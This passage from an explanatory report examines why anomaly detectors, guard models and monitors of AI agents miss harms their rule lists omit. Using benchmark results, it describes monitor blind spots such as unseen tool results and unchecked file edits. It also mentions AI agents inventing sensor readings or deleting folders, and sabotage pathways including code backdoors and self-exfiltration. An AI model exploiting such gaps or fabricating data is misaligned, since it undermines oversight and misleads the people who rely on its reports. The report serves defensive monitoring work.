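With perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms are real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are. Recall affects this share much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, reducing recall from 100% to 70% still leaves 58% of alarms real. Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false.

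His figures are assumptions about one site, and the arithmetic also applies to signature systems. He doubted that even these could reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of the intrusions. He warned that broadening a signature to catch variations of an attack raises the risk of false alarms.

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why organisations seldom used anomaly detection although researchers had published so much about it. One reason was that mistakes do more harm in detecting attacks than in recommending books, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be disastrous. Network traffic also varies so much that it is hard to define what is normal, and researchers had little realistic data for training and testing. Detectors reported only that something was unusual, so an analyst had to work out whether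 it was an attack.

They argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has seen before than at finding something new. They advised designers to keep the scope narrow and decide which attacks a system should find, which tends to produce a list again. Some of their reasons may be weaker now, because a language model can at least explain why a transcript looks suspicious. Others seem to still apply, because agents' work also varies a great deal and harmful runs are rare.

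### How labelled shirts hid the boots

A detector can also learn from many normal cases and a few labelled anomalies. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, found that adding the labelled anomalies can make a detector worse at catching other kinds of anomaly, even though the extra information should help.

One of their experiments used small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories, with tops as normal and the other nine kinds as anomalies. They trained a detector called Deep SVDD on 6,000 pictures of tops. It learns to place tops close to a central point in an abstract space, and the further a new picture lands from that point, the higher its anomaly score. A related detector, Deep SAD, also received 600 labelled anomalies and learned to push them away from the centre. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged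 5% of tops, then measured recall separately for each kind of anomaly.

The table gives average recall over 100 training runs. An asterisk marks a kind that was labelled in training.

| Kind of anomaly | No labelled anomalies | Shirts labelled | Sneakers labelled | Half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71%* | 11% | 69%* |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
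| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100%* | 100%* |

Training on labelled shirts made the detector much better at catching pullovers and coats, which look like shirts. But its recall on boots fell from 92% to 29%, and it also missed many more sneakers and trousers. Training on labelled sneakers improved recall on sandals, boots and bags and barely reduced it on other items.

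The difference depends on how closely the labelled anomalies resemble normal data. Shirts look much more like tops than sneakers do. Ye and colleagues suggest that labelled anomalies close to the normal data force larger changes in how the detector scores everything. To separate shirts from tops, for instance, it may have to rely on details such as collars and sleeves, which don't help it recognise a boot. Detection tends to get worse for the kinds of anomaly least like the labelled ones.

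When shirts were labelled, mean recall across the eight kinds without labels rose slightly, from 38% to 40%, because the gains on pullovers and coats outweighed the losses. The average hides those losses, so a safety team that reports a single figure for unlisted harms could miss a similar collapse in recall on one of them.

The same pattern appeared in recordings of mobile radio signals. A detector trained only on normal signals caught 99% of two kinds of wideband attack and almost no narrowband attacks. After training on one kind of narrowband attack, which resembled normal use, it caught 99% of that kind and 93% of the other, but only 38% and 50% of the two wideband kinds. Training on a wideband attack instead, which looked very different from normal use, caused no such loss, though the detector still caught only 3% to 6% of narrowband attacks.

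The size of the loss also depends on the detector. Ye and colleagues tested autoencoders, which learn to compress and rebuild normal pictures and flag those they rebuild badly. Training with shirts labelled as anomalies cut an autoencoder's recall from 98% to 90% on boots and from 59% to 7% on trousers.

All these results are for a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day at Axelsson's hypothetical site. If the false-alarm rate were low enough for the site's staff to handle, recall would probably be much lower.

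Ye and colleagues also calculated how many test cases are enough to measure a change in recall reliably. If a share α of the cases are anomalies and the acceptable error is ε, the number grows roughly in proportion to 1/(α²ε²). When anomalies are rare, halving their share therefore roughly quadruples this number.

### Why an unseen anomaly can look normal

Labelled anomalies can mislead a detector even if it learns perfectly from them. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, explain this with blood pressure. Suppose every known sick patient has high blood pressure, and a new patient's is dangerously low. A classifier that has learned to separate healthy people from known patients calls a reading x normal if:

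h₁(x) / h₂(x) ≥ ρ

Here h₁ is how common the reading is among healthy people, h₂ is how common it is among the anomalies in the training data, and ρ is a threshold. Suppose ρ is 1 and, for the low reading, h₁ is 0.01 and h₂ is 0.0001. The reading is rare among healthy people but even rarer among known patients. The ratio h₁/h₂ is 100, so the classifier calls the patient healthy.

Lau and colleagues add synthetic anomalies to the training data, drawn at random from the whole range of possible readings. If the synthetic ones make up half of the anomalies and have a density of 1 everywhere, h₂ becomes 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.5. The ratio falls to 0.02, and the classifier flags the patient. Lau and colleagues tested this method on five real datasets and found it can improve detection of both known and unknown anomalies.

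This works when a computer can easily generate plausible cases at random. A random string of characters looks nothing like a harmful agent transcript, so a monitor trained to flag such strings would learn little about harm.

### Training on broad outliers

Outlier exposure uses a more realistic substitute, a large and varied collection of real examples unrelated to the normal data. For instance, a team that wants to detect anything other than ships trains a classifier to separate pictures of ships from thousands of pictures of other things, without trying to list the anomalies the classifier will encounter.

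Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, compared training on broad outliers with training on a narrow set of known anomalies. They used handwritten digits in seven colours. Red digits were normal, and so was the digit one in any colour. One classifier learned to separate normal digits from coloured letters, which served as the broad outliers. Another learned to separate normal digits from real anomalies that were all blue.

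The researchers compared the two using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots a detector's recall against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case. A perfect detector scores 100, and guessing scores 50. Because AUROC covers every threshold, it includes performance at false-alarm rates that nobody would accept in practice.

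The classifier trained on letters scored 98, and the one trained on blue anomalies scored 75. The test included blue anomalies, so the second classifier probably scored below 75 on other colours. If blue made up one sixth of the anomalies and the classifier ranked those perfectly, its average on the other five colours would be 70.

To see what the classifiers had learned, Liznerski and colleagues trained another program to alter anomalies until a classifier accepted them as normal. With the classifier trained on letters, the program correctly turned the anomalies red or changed them into a one. With the other classifier, the program roughly succeeded on a blue zero, but not on unseen examples such as a cyan five or a yellow eight. The researchers conclude that this classifier had become biased towards treating blue as the sign of an anomaly.

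Both classifiers were trained on anomalies, so the fall from 98 to 75 doesn't show that training on known anomalies is worse than training on none. Deep SVDD, which was trained only on normal digits, averaged 77 across seven versions of the task. The classifier trained on blue examples therefore seems to have done about as well as a detector trained without anomalies.

Broad outliers produced an even larger gain on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The classifier averaged 96.0 on it, and Deep SVDD averaged 55.4. But the outliers in these experiments had a lot in common with the test anomalies. The coloured letters came in the same seven colours as the digits, and the outliers for CIFAR-10 were photographs from a similar collection. Liznerski and colleagues note that outliers sometimes represent the real anomalies poorly, especially when the normal data are not ordinary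 photographs. To monitor agents this way, somebody would have to collect transcripts varied enough to resemble harms that nobody has thought of.

### More kinds of labelled anomaly

Training on known anomalies may also work better when they are more varied. *AnoOnly* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on CIFAR-10, treating one kind of object as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The labelled anomalies came from one, three or five of the nine kinds and always made up 10% of all anomalies. The table gives AUROC on the kinds without labels.

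| Detector | 1 kind labelled | 3 kinds labelled | 5 kinds labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SAD | 68.8 | 65.4 | 63.5 |
| Deep SAD, labelled anomalies repeated | 72.1 | 75.1 | 77.6 |
| AnoOnly | 71.7 | 78.9 | 79.9 |

Ordinary Deep SAD was worse at detecting unseen kinds of anomaly when the labelled anomalies were more varied. Its score on the labelled kinds also fell, from 72.2 to 65.1, so it was not simply specialising in those. Zhou and colleagues think it learned too little from any of the anomalies because normal pictures vastly outnumbered them.

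Repeating the labelled anomalies more often during training reversed the trend. AnoOnly also reversed it, by removing the part of the training objective that pulls normal cases towards the centre, so that only the labelled anomalies are scored directly. The detector still learns about normal data through batch normalisation, which rescales each small batch of cases by its average and spread. Most cases in a batch are normal, so these figures mainly describe normal data. However, AnoOnly makes the detector less precise about normal cases, which is a serious problem where false alarms are expensive.

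These results show that varied examples can help a detector find unseen kinds of anomaly. The comparison includes no detector trained only on normal data, so it doesn't establish whether training with examples works better than training without them. The set of unseen kinds also shrank from eight to six and then four as more were labelled, so some of the rise could come from easier anomalies remaining in the test.

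The clothing experiment gives more direct evidence that variety helps. When half of the labelled anomalies were shirts and half were sneakers, recall on boots was 95%, compared with 29% when all of them were shirts. But recall on trousers, which resemble neither shirts nor sneakers, fell to 5%, so a longer list of examples can improve detection of some anomalies and still miss others.

### Unseen anomalies in a 2026 benchmark

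Deep SVDD and Deep SAD date from 2018 and 2020, and newer detectors do much better. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 methods on 61 datasets. Its main measure was AUCPR, the area under the curve of precision (the share of flags that are correct) against recall (the share of anomalies that are flagged). A perfect score is 1. On tables of data with 10% of the anomalies labelled, Deep SAD scored 0.568 and the best method, a tabular foundation model, scored 0.773. Such a model is trained in advance to make predictions from many kinds of table.

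Labels help when the test anomalies are of the same kinds as the labelled ones. The median method without labels scored 0.365 on the tables. DevNet, a specialised anomaly detector, scored 0.555 with 1% of the anomalies labelled, and TabPFN, another foundation model, scored 0.900 with all of them labelled.

Yao and colleagues then held some kinds of anomaly out of training and gradually raised their share of the test. In one setting, the known anomalies were far from the normal data and the held-out ones were close to it. The specialised detectors led when every test anomaly was a known kind. As the share of unseen kinds grew, the specialised detectors' scores dropped sharply, and the foundation models and CatBoost, a standard classifier, overtook them. These general-purpose methods lost less accuracy and stayed competitive even when most anomalies were unseen kinds.

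Methods that model only what is normal performed more consistently, because they did not depend on known kinds of anomaly. But their performance was low, usually no better than that of methods that use no labels. They did well mainly when the unseen anomalies were far from normal and therefore easy to spot.

On pictures of damaged metal nuts, DevNet gave high scores to the kinds of damage it had learned and almost zero to the others. GANomaly, which models normal nuts, detected both the learned and the unseen kinds but gave many false alarms. LimiX, a foundation model, drew compact boundaries that included both.

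These results are compatible with those of the clothing experiment, in which labelled anomalies far from normal did little harm. The two studies make different comparisons. Yao and colleagues measured how much worse a detector does on unseen kinds of anomaly than on known ones, while Ye and colleagues compared detectors trained with and without labelled anomalies. With labelled sneakers, the clothing detector caught all the sneakers but only 13% of coats, a large gap between known and unseen kinds. But it had caught only 14% of coats without any labels, so the labels had made it little worse at detecting them.

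The benchmark is therefore a reason to prefer a broadly trained model over a specialised one when new kinds of anomaly are likely. It does not show whether labelled anomalies that resemble normal data would distort a foundation model as badly as they distorted Deep SAD.

### When known examples help

Training on known anomalies is safest when the examples are varied and clearly different from normal cases. The risk is greatest when the examples cover only one or two kinds of anomaly that look almost normal, because the detector may stop catching more obvious ones. Yet a safety team most wants to add examples that look almost normal, because harms that resemble ordinary work are the hardest to detect.

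At the lift company, made-up sensor readings look very much like real ones. If the company trained a detector on many examples of made-up readings, it would have to check that the detector still caught an agent that deletes a whole folder. There is no agreed measure of how similar two transcripts are, so the company couldn't predict the effect of this training from the examples alone. It would have to test the detector on each kind of harm separately, before and after adding the new examples.

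The company could also keep a detector trained only on normal transcripts and run it alongside the new one. Axelsson notes that security researchers were already proposing to combine the two approaches in the 1980s. In the clothing experiment, flagging anything that either detector flagged would have caught at least 92% of boots and 90% of pullovers. The false-alarm rate would have been between 5% and 10%, depending on how often both detectors flagged the same tops.

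Putting a hazard list in a prompt doesn't retrain the model, so it may not distort detection the way training on known anomalies can. Tests of guard models on held-out categories provide closer evidence.

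## Guard models that read a list of rules

Many guard models receive their rules in the prompt, together with the text they classify as safe or unsafe. A tester can therefore delete one rule and see whether the classification changes, without retraining the model.

### Llama Guard's categories

Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern that most open guard models follow. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, describe how it works. The model reads a list of hazards and then the text, and answers "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. The list comes from AILuminate, a public standard whose first version names 12 hazards:

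- violent crime, nonviolent crime, sexual crime and child sexual abuse
- weapons capable of mass harm
- hate, defamation, and suicide and self-harm
- sexual content
- bad specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice
- violations of privacy and of intellectual property

Llama Guard 4, from 2025, has 14 categories, including elections and the abuse of tools that run code. A request to forge a lift's maintenance record would probably count as fraud, which falls under its category for nonviolent crimes. A report in which an agent filled nine missing days with an average is harder to classify, because nobody asked for deception and the text looks ordinary.

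An operator can put a different list in Llama Guard's prompt, but the model was trained on its own categories, and researchers generally treat it as a guard with a fixed list.

Llama Guard's gaps can also spread to other models. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts, then trained their seven-category classifier on the labels. If Llama Guard labels a prompt with an unlisted harm "safe", the smaller model is trained to do the same. The researchers overrode "safe" labels in some datasets that contain only harmful prompts, which prevents some of these errors.

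### Rules supplied at run time

Newer guard models accept any written policy when they run. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to reason from whatever policy the operator provides. The lift company could write "do not report a reading that no sensor produced" and start using the rule the same day. *DynaGuard* (2025) presents a similar family of models, which also did well on rules not in their training data.

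This flexibility helps when the rules are unusual. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao compared guards on PolicyGuardBench, a collection of policy violations by agents that use websites. They scored each guard by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 59.5%, and the smaller of two DynaGuard models had 77.0%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model given the policy in its prompt, had 87.8%.

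A guard that accepts any policy may still apply it badly. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the two models judged each text under several policies at once and got every policy right for 46.3% and 43.6% of texts. This measure is strict, since a model that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, independently, would get all ten right for only 48% of texts. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform a model that reasons from the written policy.

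### Deleting the violated rule

Li, Zhao and Xiao also tested whether guards use the rules they receive. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, with and without written reasoning, and DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard built on a Qwen3 model. Each model first judged texts with the full policy. The researchers then deleted only the rule or rules that a text violated and, in a separate condition, the whole policy.

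| Model | F1, full policy | F1, no policy | Verdict changed to "safe" after deletion of the violated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | below 6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 55.1% | below 6% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6% | below 6% | 36% |

The researchers count a change to "safe" as correct, but an overseer who wants to hear about unlisted harms would count it as a miss. By that standard, the model with reasoning did worst, with a miss rate of 82%.

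Li and colleagues do not say whether the percentages cover only violations that a model had flagged at first, though their description of verdicts that "flip" suggests they do. This matters most for Qwen3-4B without reasoning, whose low F1 suggests that it missed most violations even with the rule in place. A text judged "safe" both times shows nothing about the rule's effect.

The researchers used the opposite standard to score the results without any policy. They counted "safe" as an error on every text that had violated the original policy, even though no remaining rule forbade it. This scoring is more useful for studying unlisted harms. If half of a model's flags are correct, an F1 of 6% corresponds to a recall of about 3%, so these guards flagged almost nothing without a list.

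This makes DynaGuard's 36% harder to interpret. The model seems to have kept about two thirds of its flags after the relevant rule was removed, which could mean that it can recognise harm without a rule against it. But then it should also have flagged many of the same texts when given no policy. Perhaps it flags violations only when given some list of rules, or it applied one of the remaining rules too broadly. Li and colleagues suspect that it learned which kinds of text tend to be violations in its training data, instead of checking each text against the rules. That would help it catch familiar harms but not new kinds.

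It is also unclear how many of the violations are harms in any ordinary sense. The F1 scores match those for an altered version of DynaBench, the test set that accompanies DynaGuard. Its policies contain 13.8 rules on average and up to 91. *LPG* does not break the violations down by seriousness, but its examples of rules that companies need range from a ban on discrimination in hiring to a requirement that a financial chatbot include regulatory disclaimers. A guard could not be expected to notice a missing disclaimer unless a rule required one. If most of the violations are of this kind, the changes to "safe" are weak evidence of whether a guard would overlook a serious unlisted harm.

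In a better test, people who have not seen the rules would judge which texts are harmful. Changes to "safe" on those texts would count as misses, and changes to "safe" on the other texts would count as correct rule-following. The researchers would only need to divide their existing results into these two groups.

### Topics left out of training

A different kind of guard did much better on missing categories. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) built a small classifier that labels a prompt safe or unsafe and highlights the words that explain the label. They trained one version on all of WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts sorted by risk topic, and another on the same collection without any examples of four randomly chosen topics. They measured F1 on each of those four topics.

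| Topic | F1, topic included in training | F1, topic left out |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |
| Disinformation | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% |

Detection barely changed for three of the topics. This is the best evidence so far that a guard model can learn a general idea of harm from a limited set of examples. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the classifier does not depend on memorised words for each topic.

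The copyright result is probably worse than it looks. WildGuardMix attaches topics to unsafe prompts, so each topic's test may have contained no safe ones. In that case precision would be 100%, and the drop in F1 from 87.3% to 62.2% would mean the classifier went from catching 77% of copyright violations to catching 45%. Without safe prompts, the test also could not measure whether leaving out the topics affected false alarms.

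The other three topics may have been easy because related ones stayed in the training data. The dataset has a separate category for misinformation that causes material harm, so the classifier still had similar examples to train on when disinformation was removed. Prompts about cyberattacks also remained and may have helped with fraud. Copyright has no similar category, though it may also have been harder because a request to reproduce a book is less alarming than a request to hurt somebody.

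Training on a different dataset had a larger effect than removing a topic usually did. The largest version of the classifier scored 87.7% on WildGuardMix after training on it, 79.0% after training on Aegis 2.0 and 67.5% after training on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. These datasets differ in how they define "unsafe" as well as in their topics and style, so not all of the drop reflects unfamiliar harms. But a new harm from real use is likely to differ from the training data in several of these ways, while the held-out topics differed only in subject.

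The good results on held-out topics are consistent with those of the removal test because the two kinds of guard perform different tasks. Islam and Surdeanu's classifier learned only to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. It receives no list with the prompt, so nothing in its input suggests that fraud doesn't count as unsafe. The guards in the removal test had to decide whether a text broke one of the rules they were given, and if the relevant rule was missing, the right answer was no. They might well recognise the same text as harmful if asked that instead, as Shin's models did when he asked for all significant findings.

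The tests also used different material, since the held-out topics are widely recognised harms, while many violations in the removal test may matter only to one company. A researcher could measure how much the list itself contributes by giving WildGuardMix prompts to a guard that reads rules, once with all the topics named and once with four missing, and comparing its results with the classifier's.

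### Uneven detection of listed harms

A guard model can miss a harm even when its list names that harm. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 texts. The table gives the recall of three of them and shows which kinds of harm match a category in Llama Guard's list.

| Kind of harm | Llama Guard category | Llama Guard 4 | DynaGuard | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
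|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Yes | 82% | 95% | 61% |
| Violence | Yes | 81% | 91% | 37% |
| Health misinformation | Partly | 57% | 73% | 22% |
| Hate speech | Yes | 33% | 76% | 34% |
| Sexual content | Yes | 30% | 68% | 27% |
| Threats | No | 21% | 57% | 11% |
| Harassment | No | 19% | 54% | 23% |
| Profanity | No | 12% | 48% | 9% |

Llama Guard did worst on the three harms that have no category of their own, as one would expect if the list caused the misses. But gpt-oss-safeguard received a policy for each kind of harm and did even worse than Llama Guard on threats and profanity. These harms seem harder to detect, or the labels may be less reliable. About 73% of the harmful texts came from a dataset that the researchers labelled using automatic toxicity scores, and a guard could reasonably disagree with many of those labels.

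A guard model's score depends heavily on the policy and test data. OpenAI reports an F1 of 82.9% for gpt-oss-safeguard on an older moderation dataset, using OpenAI's own policies. The same model's F1 was 38.0% in Harsh and colleagues' test. A company therefore can't assume that a guard's published score will apply to rules the company has written itself.

High recall can also be misleading. Alibaba's Qwen Guard found the largest share of harmful texts, 84%, but it also flagged about 46% of the harmless ones.

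Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, found even larger differences between subjects. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents and generated matching safe and unsafe examples. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the cybersecurity violations, but only 29% of those involving code generation. It caught about 3% of those under the GDPR, the European data protection law, even though its list includes a privacy category.

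Other guards can detect at least some of these violations. MDJudge 2 caught 85% of the GDPR violations, and its F1 of 81.7% implies that about 79% of its flags were correct. WildGuard caught 90%, but its F1 of 66.4% implies that only about 53% of its flags were correct. If half of the examples were safe, as the paired design suggests, WildGuard did little better than a guard that flags everything.

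New versions of a guard model don't improve evenly across harms. On examples based on Instagram's rules, Llama Guard's F1 for misinformation rose from 4.5% in the first version to 69.2% in the fourth, while its F1 for hate speech fell from 77.7% in the third version to 73.4% in the fourth. Its recall on GDPR violations fell from 60% in the second version to 3% in the fourth. A company that updates its guard model could stop detecting some harms even though its own rules haven't changed.

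In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the unevenness to using one model for every threat. They tested guards on 32,460 examples in 15 categories and argue that different threats need different boundaries between safe and unsafe, which are hard to fit into one model. Their system sends each text to a specialised guard, and its designers can add another guard when a new threat appears. This makes the list easier to extend, but somebody still has to identify the new threat first.

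### Training data made from a list

A longer list could leave fewer harms unlisted, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses one of the longest. Astroware AI wrote 29 policies on harmful requests and 17 on harmless ones, divided them into 2,940 subcategories, and used language models to generate training prompts for each subcategory. The final collection has about 1.26 million records, 35% of them harmful. Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart on the same topic with similar vocabulary, so that the guard learns to distinguish, for example, a request for help with arson from a question about investigating a fire.

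The resulting guard is small and performs well on ordinary tests. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones.

Its designers point out that when a list determines which examples exist, coverage can only be as complete as the list. A broad instruction such as "write prompts about violence" tends to produce a few typical cases, and finer subcategories make the generated prompts more varied. But no part of the process aims to produce a harm that fits none of the subcategories. The designers note that guards trained on collected data do not have this limitation, since real users' prompts can include harms that nobody planned for.

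One of the 29 policies is a "general" catch-all. In this kind of pipeline, even a catch-all has to be split into subcategories before it can be used to generate examples, so it probably adds more named harms instead of preparing the guard for unnamed ones. The guard might still generalise from its many examples, as Islam and Surdeanu's classifier did. A test could remove whole policies before the data are generated and measure whether the guard still catches the harms they cover.

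Conversely, a list can name a harm that has no examples in the training data. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues wanted their classifier to cover leaks of confidential company information, which the AILuminate standard omits. They found no public collection of such leaks, so they added the harm to the definition of a broader category for sensitive information. The classifier therefore had no dedicated training examples of corporate leaks.

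### The cost of following the list exactly

When a guard model follows its list exactly, an operator can predict the effect of adding or deleting a rule. A reviewer can also look for blind spots by reading the list, but any harm missing from the list that the reviewer also overlooks will get through.

A guard that goes beyond its list may catch some harms the list omits, but it is harder to audit. The guard in *LPG* returns "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the number of the violated rule. If a guard with this format flags an unlisted harm, it has to cite a rule that doesn't apply, and anyone who checks the citation will record a false alarm. Written reasoning could explain such a flag, but OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy it received.

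Some guards also depart from their lists in ways unrelated to harm, so a departure is not necessarily a sign of better judgement. When Li and colleagues rearranged the rules in each policy without changing their content, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%, and its verdict on a given text stayed the same only 87% of the time.

Much of the difficulty is that a missing rule is ambiguous. The lift company might leave out "spending money without approval" because it has given the agent a budget, and "inventing sensor readings" because nobody thought of it. A guard that receives only the list of forbidden actions can't distinguish these cases. The company could also list what it allows, much as each HaloGuard policy describes legitimate uses close to the harmful ones. It could then ask the guard to use a separate field to report serious harms that appear on neither list.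 These reports wouldn't have to cite a rule, and reviewers could count their false alarms separately.

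## How monitors of AI agents are instructed

A guard model usually judges a single message or exchange. A monitor of an agent may have to judge a run with hundreds of tool calls, so its designers also decide how much of the run it reads and when it gives a verdict. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) describe any such monitor by three choices: which parts of the transcript it receives, after which messages it gives a score, and how it calculates that score.

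In their tests the monitor rates suspicion from 1 to 10. If σₜ is the score after message t and θ is a threshold, the first flag comes at:

t* = the smallest t for which σₜ ≥ θ

If no score reaches the threshold θ, the monitor flags nothing. A lower threshold catches more harm but also sends more harmless runs to reviewers. Some monitors output only yes or no, while many also write an explanation. An online monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out and can block it, while an offline monitor checks the run afterwards and can only alert people.

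Even a well-instructed monitor can miss a harm if it doesn't receive the information that would reveal it. At the lift company, the sensor readings enter the transcript as the result of a tool call. A monitor that reads only the agent's commands would see the agent write a complete report but could not tell that nine days of readings were missing, even if its hazard list included "invented readings".

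### Anthropic's online monitor

Anthropic's auto mode, the coding monitor with more than twenty block rules, has a restricted view of this kind. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results that tools return. Anthropic leaves out the prose so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to make a wrong decision, and the tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic restored both, the monitor did worse on the company's test set of overeager actions. The company accepts that if an agent names a job the user never mentioned, the monitor has no way to check whether the agent looked it up or made it up. The same would apply to a sensor reading that the user never mentioned.

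The block rules cover four groups of actions: those that destroy data or send it outside, those that weaken security, those that rely on things the agent has no basis to trust, and those that bypass review and affect other people's work. None of the groups is a catch-all. Anthropic's configuration guide describes the monitor's purpose more broadly, as blocking anything "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment".

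The prompt also contains a general consent test, which treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion. The test doesn't require a harm to be listed, so it is the closest thing in the prompt to a catch-all. But the monitor checks the block rules first, then the exceptions, then the user's intent, and Anthropic does not explain whether an action that matches no block rule can be blocked on intent alone.

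The lift report would probably never reach the monitor. Auto mode lets an agent read files and edit those inside its project folder without calling the monitor, because developers can review the edits later. This is reasonable for code, which developers can restore to an earlier version, but riskier for a safety report that an engineer relies on the same day.

Anthropic has since added more detailed rules about secrets and confidential data. It has also added a category of actions that the monitor should never approve, such as sending code or secrets outside. Both changes refine how the monitor treats harms that the list already covered.

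### Anthropic's offline monitor

Anthropic also reviews its employees' use of coding agents after the fact, according to its February 2026 *Risk Report*. For more than 90% of employees, a supervising model reviewed at least 10% of code edits and commands, along with the earlier actions in the run. It produced about 10,000 flags a week. Another model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a third summarised what was left. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

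The volume has since grown to roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Part of the growth may come from wider coverage, since Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. Because people review so few flags, the software that sorts them matters as much as the monitor. If it ranks a flag for an unfamiliar harm below flags for familiar ones, people are unlikely to see it.

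The *Risk Report* assesses sabotage through eight named pathways, including hidden backdoors in code and a model that copies itself out of the company's control. It also has a short section on other pathways. It states that supervisors and employees found no action that would significantly contribute to any of the pathways. That statement could still be true if a run caused a different kind of harm.

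The earlier *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* contains a similar reassurance that Anthropic knew of no kind of weakened security that its monitors had failed to catch (Anthropic, 2025). The company would have needed some other way to learn of a kind the monitors missed, such as an employee happening to notice it.

The same document includes a prompt that does have a catch-all. Researchers used it before a model's release to search the model's written reasoning for deception, harmful views and distress, scoring severity from 0 to 10. Under deception, the prompt lists three specific entries and then "Other Deception", which covers any misleading behaviour the other entries omit. One entry includes making up information without acknowledging uncertainty, which was the lift company's problem. But the prompt scores only the written reasoning, so it would miss an agent that filled the gap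 without mentioning it there. The catch-all also covers only deception, not other types of harm.

### Apollo's 281-line prompt

Few developers have published tests of which parts of a monitor's prompt matter. The July 2026 Apollo Research study mentioned earlier is the most detailed. The researchers started from a prompt of about 281 lines and removed one part at a time. Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) used each version to score 1,094 transcripts of coding agents from 1 to 10. Each transcript belonged to one of five failure modes, which each had their own variant of the prompt: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, safety and security issues, and unauthorised deletions.

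The researchers compared the monitor's scores with reference scores using average error and rank correlation. Average error, the typical distance from the reference score, was 0.975 points with the full prompt. Rank correlation measures how well the monitor orders the transcripts by severity, regardless of the exact scores. Changes of less than about 0.04 in error or 0.05 in correlation could be noise.

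| Part removed | Change in average error | Change in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Written step-by-step reasoning | +0.254 | −0.073 |
| Severity rubric | +0.084 | +0.003 |
| Worked example | +0.045 | +0.007 |
| Definition of the failure | −0.008 | +0.002 |
| Questions about context | −0.017 | +0.002 |
| Lists of inappropriate, acceptable and edge cases | −0.028 | +0.005 |
| Definition, context questions and lists together | +0.013 | −0.001 |
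| Everything except the written reasoning | +0.471 | −0.021 |

Making the monitor write out its reasoning helped far more than telling it which cases count. But the lists partly repeated other parts of the prompt. In the prompt for exposed credentials, the definition already names seven kinds of exposure, and the rubric gives examples for each score. Removing both the lists and the definition also made no clear difference, but the monitor could still tell what to look for from the rubric and the worked example.

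Removing all of that material raised the models' error against the reference scores by almost half but hardly changed how they ranked the transcripts from better to worse. A company could correct some of that error by moving its threshold. As Apollo points out, the result may also exaggerate the rubric's value, because other AI models used the same rubric to produce the reference scores.

Every version of the prompt named the failure to look for, so these results don't measure how well monitors detect unlisted harms. If an agent handles passwords properly but invents sensor readings, the correct score on the credentials prompt is 1.

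The prompt for ignored instructions might do better with the same transcript, because it covers implicit directives as well as explicit ones, and an agent that reports sensor data is implicitly supposed to use real data. A broad category can therefore partly serve as a catch-all, but it may be harder to score consistently. The average error was 1.16 points for ignored instructions and 1.36 for safety and security issues, the two broadest failure modes, compared with 0.62 for unauthorised deletions. There were only five failure modes, so the difference could have other causes.

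### Asking about actions or about content

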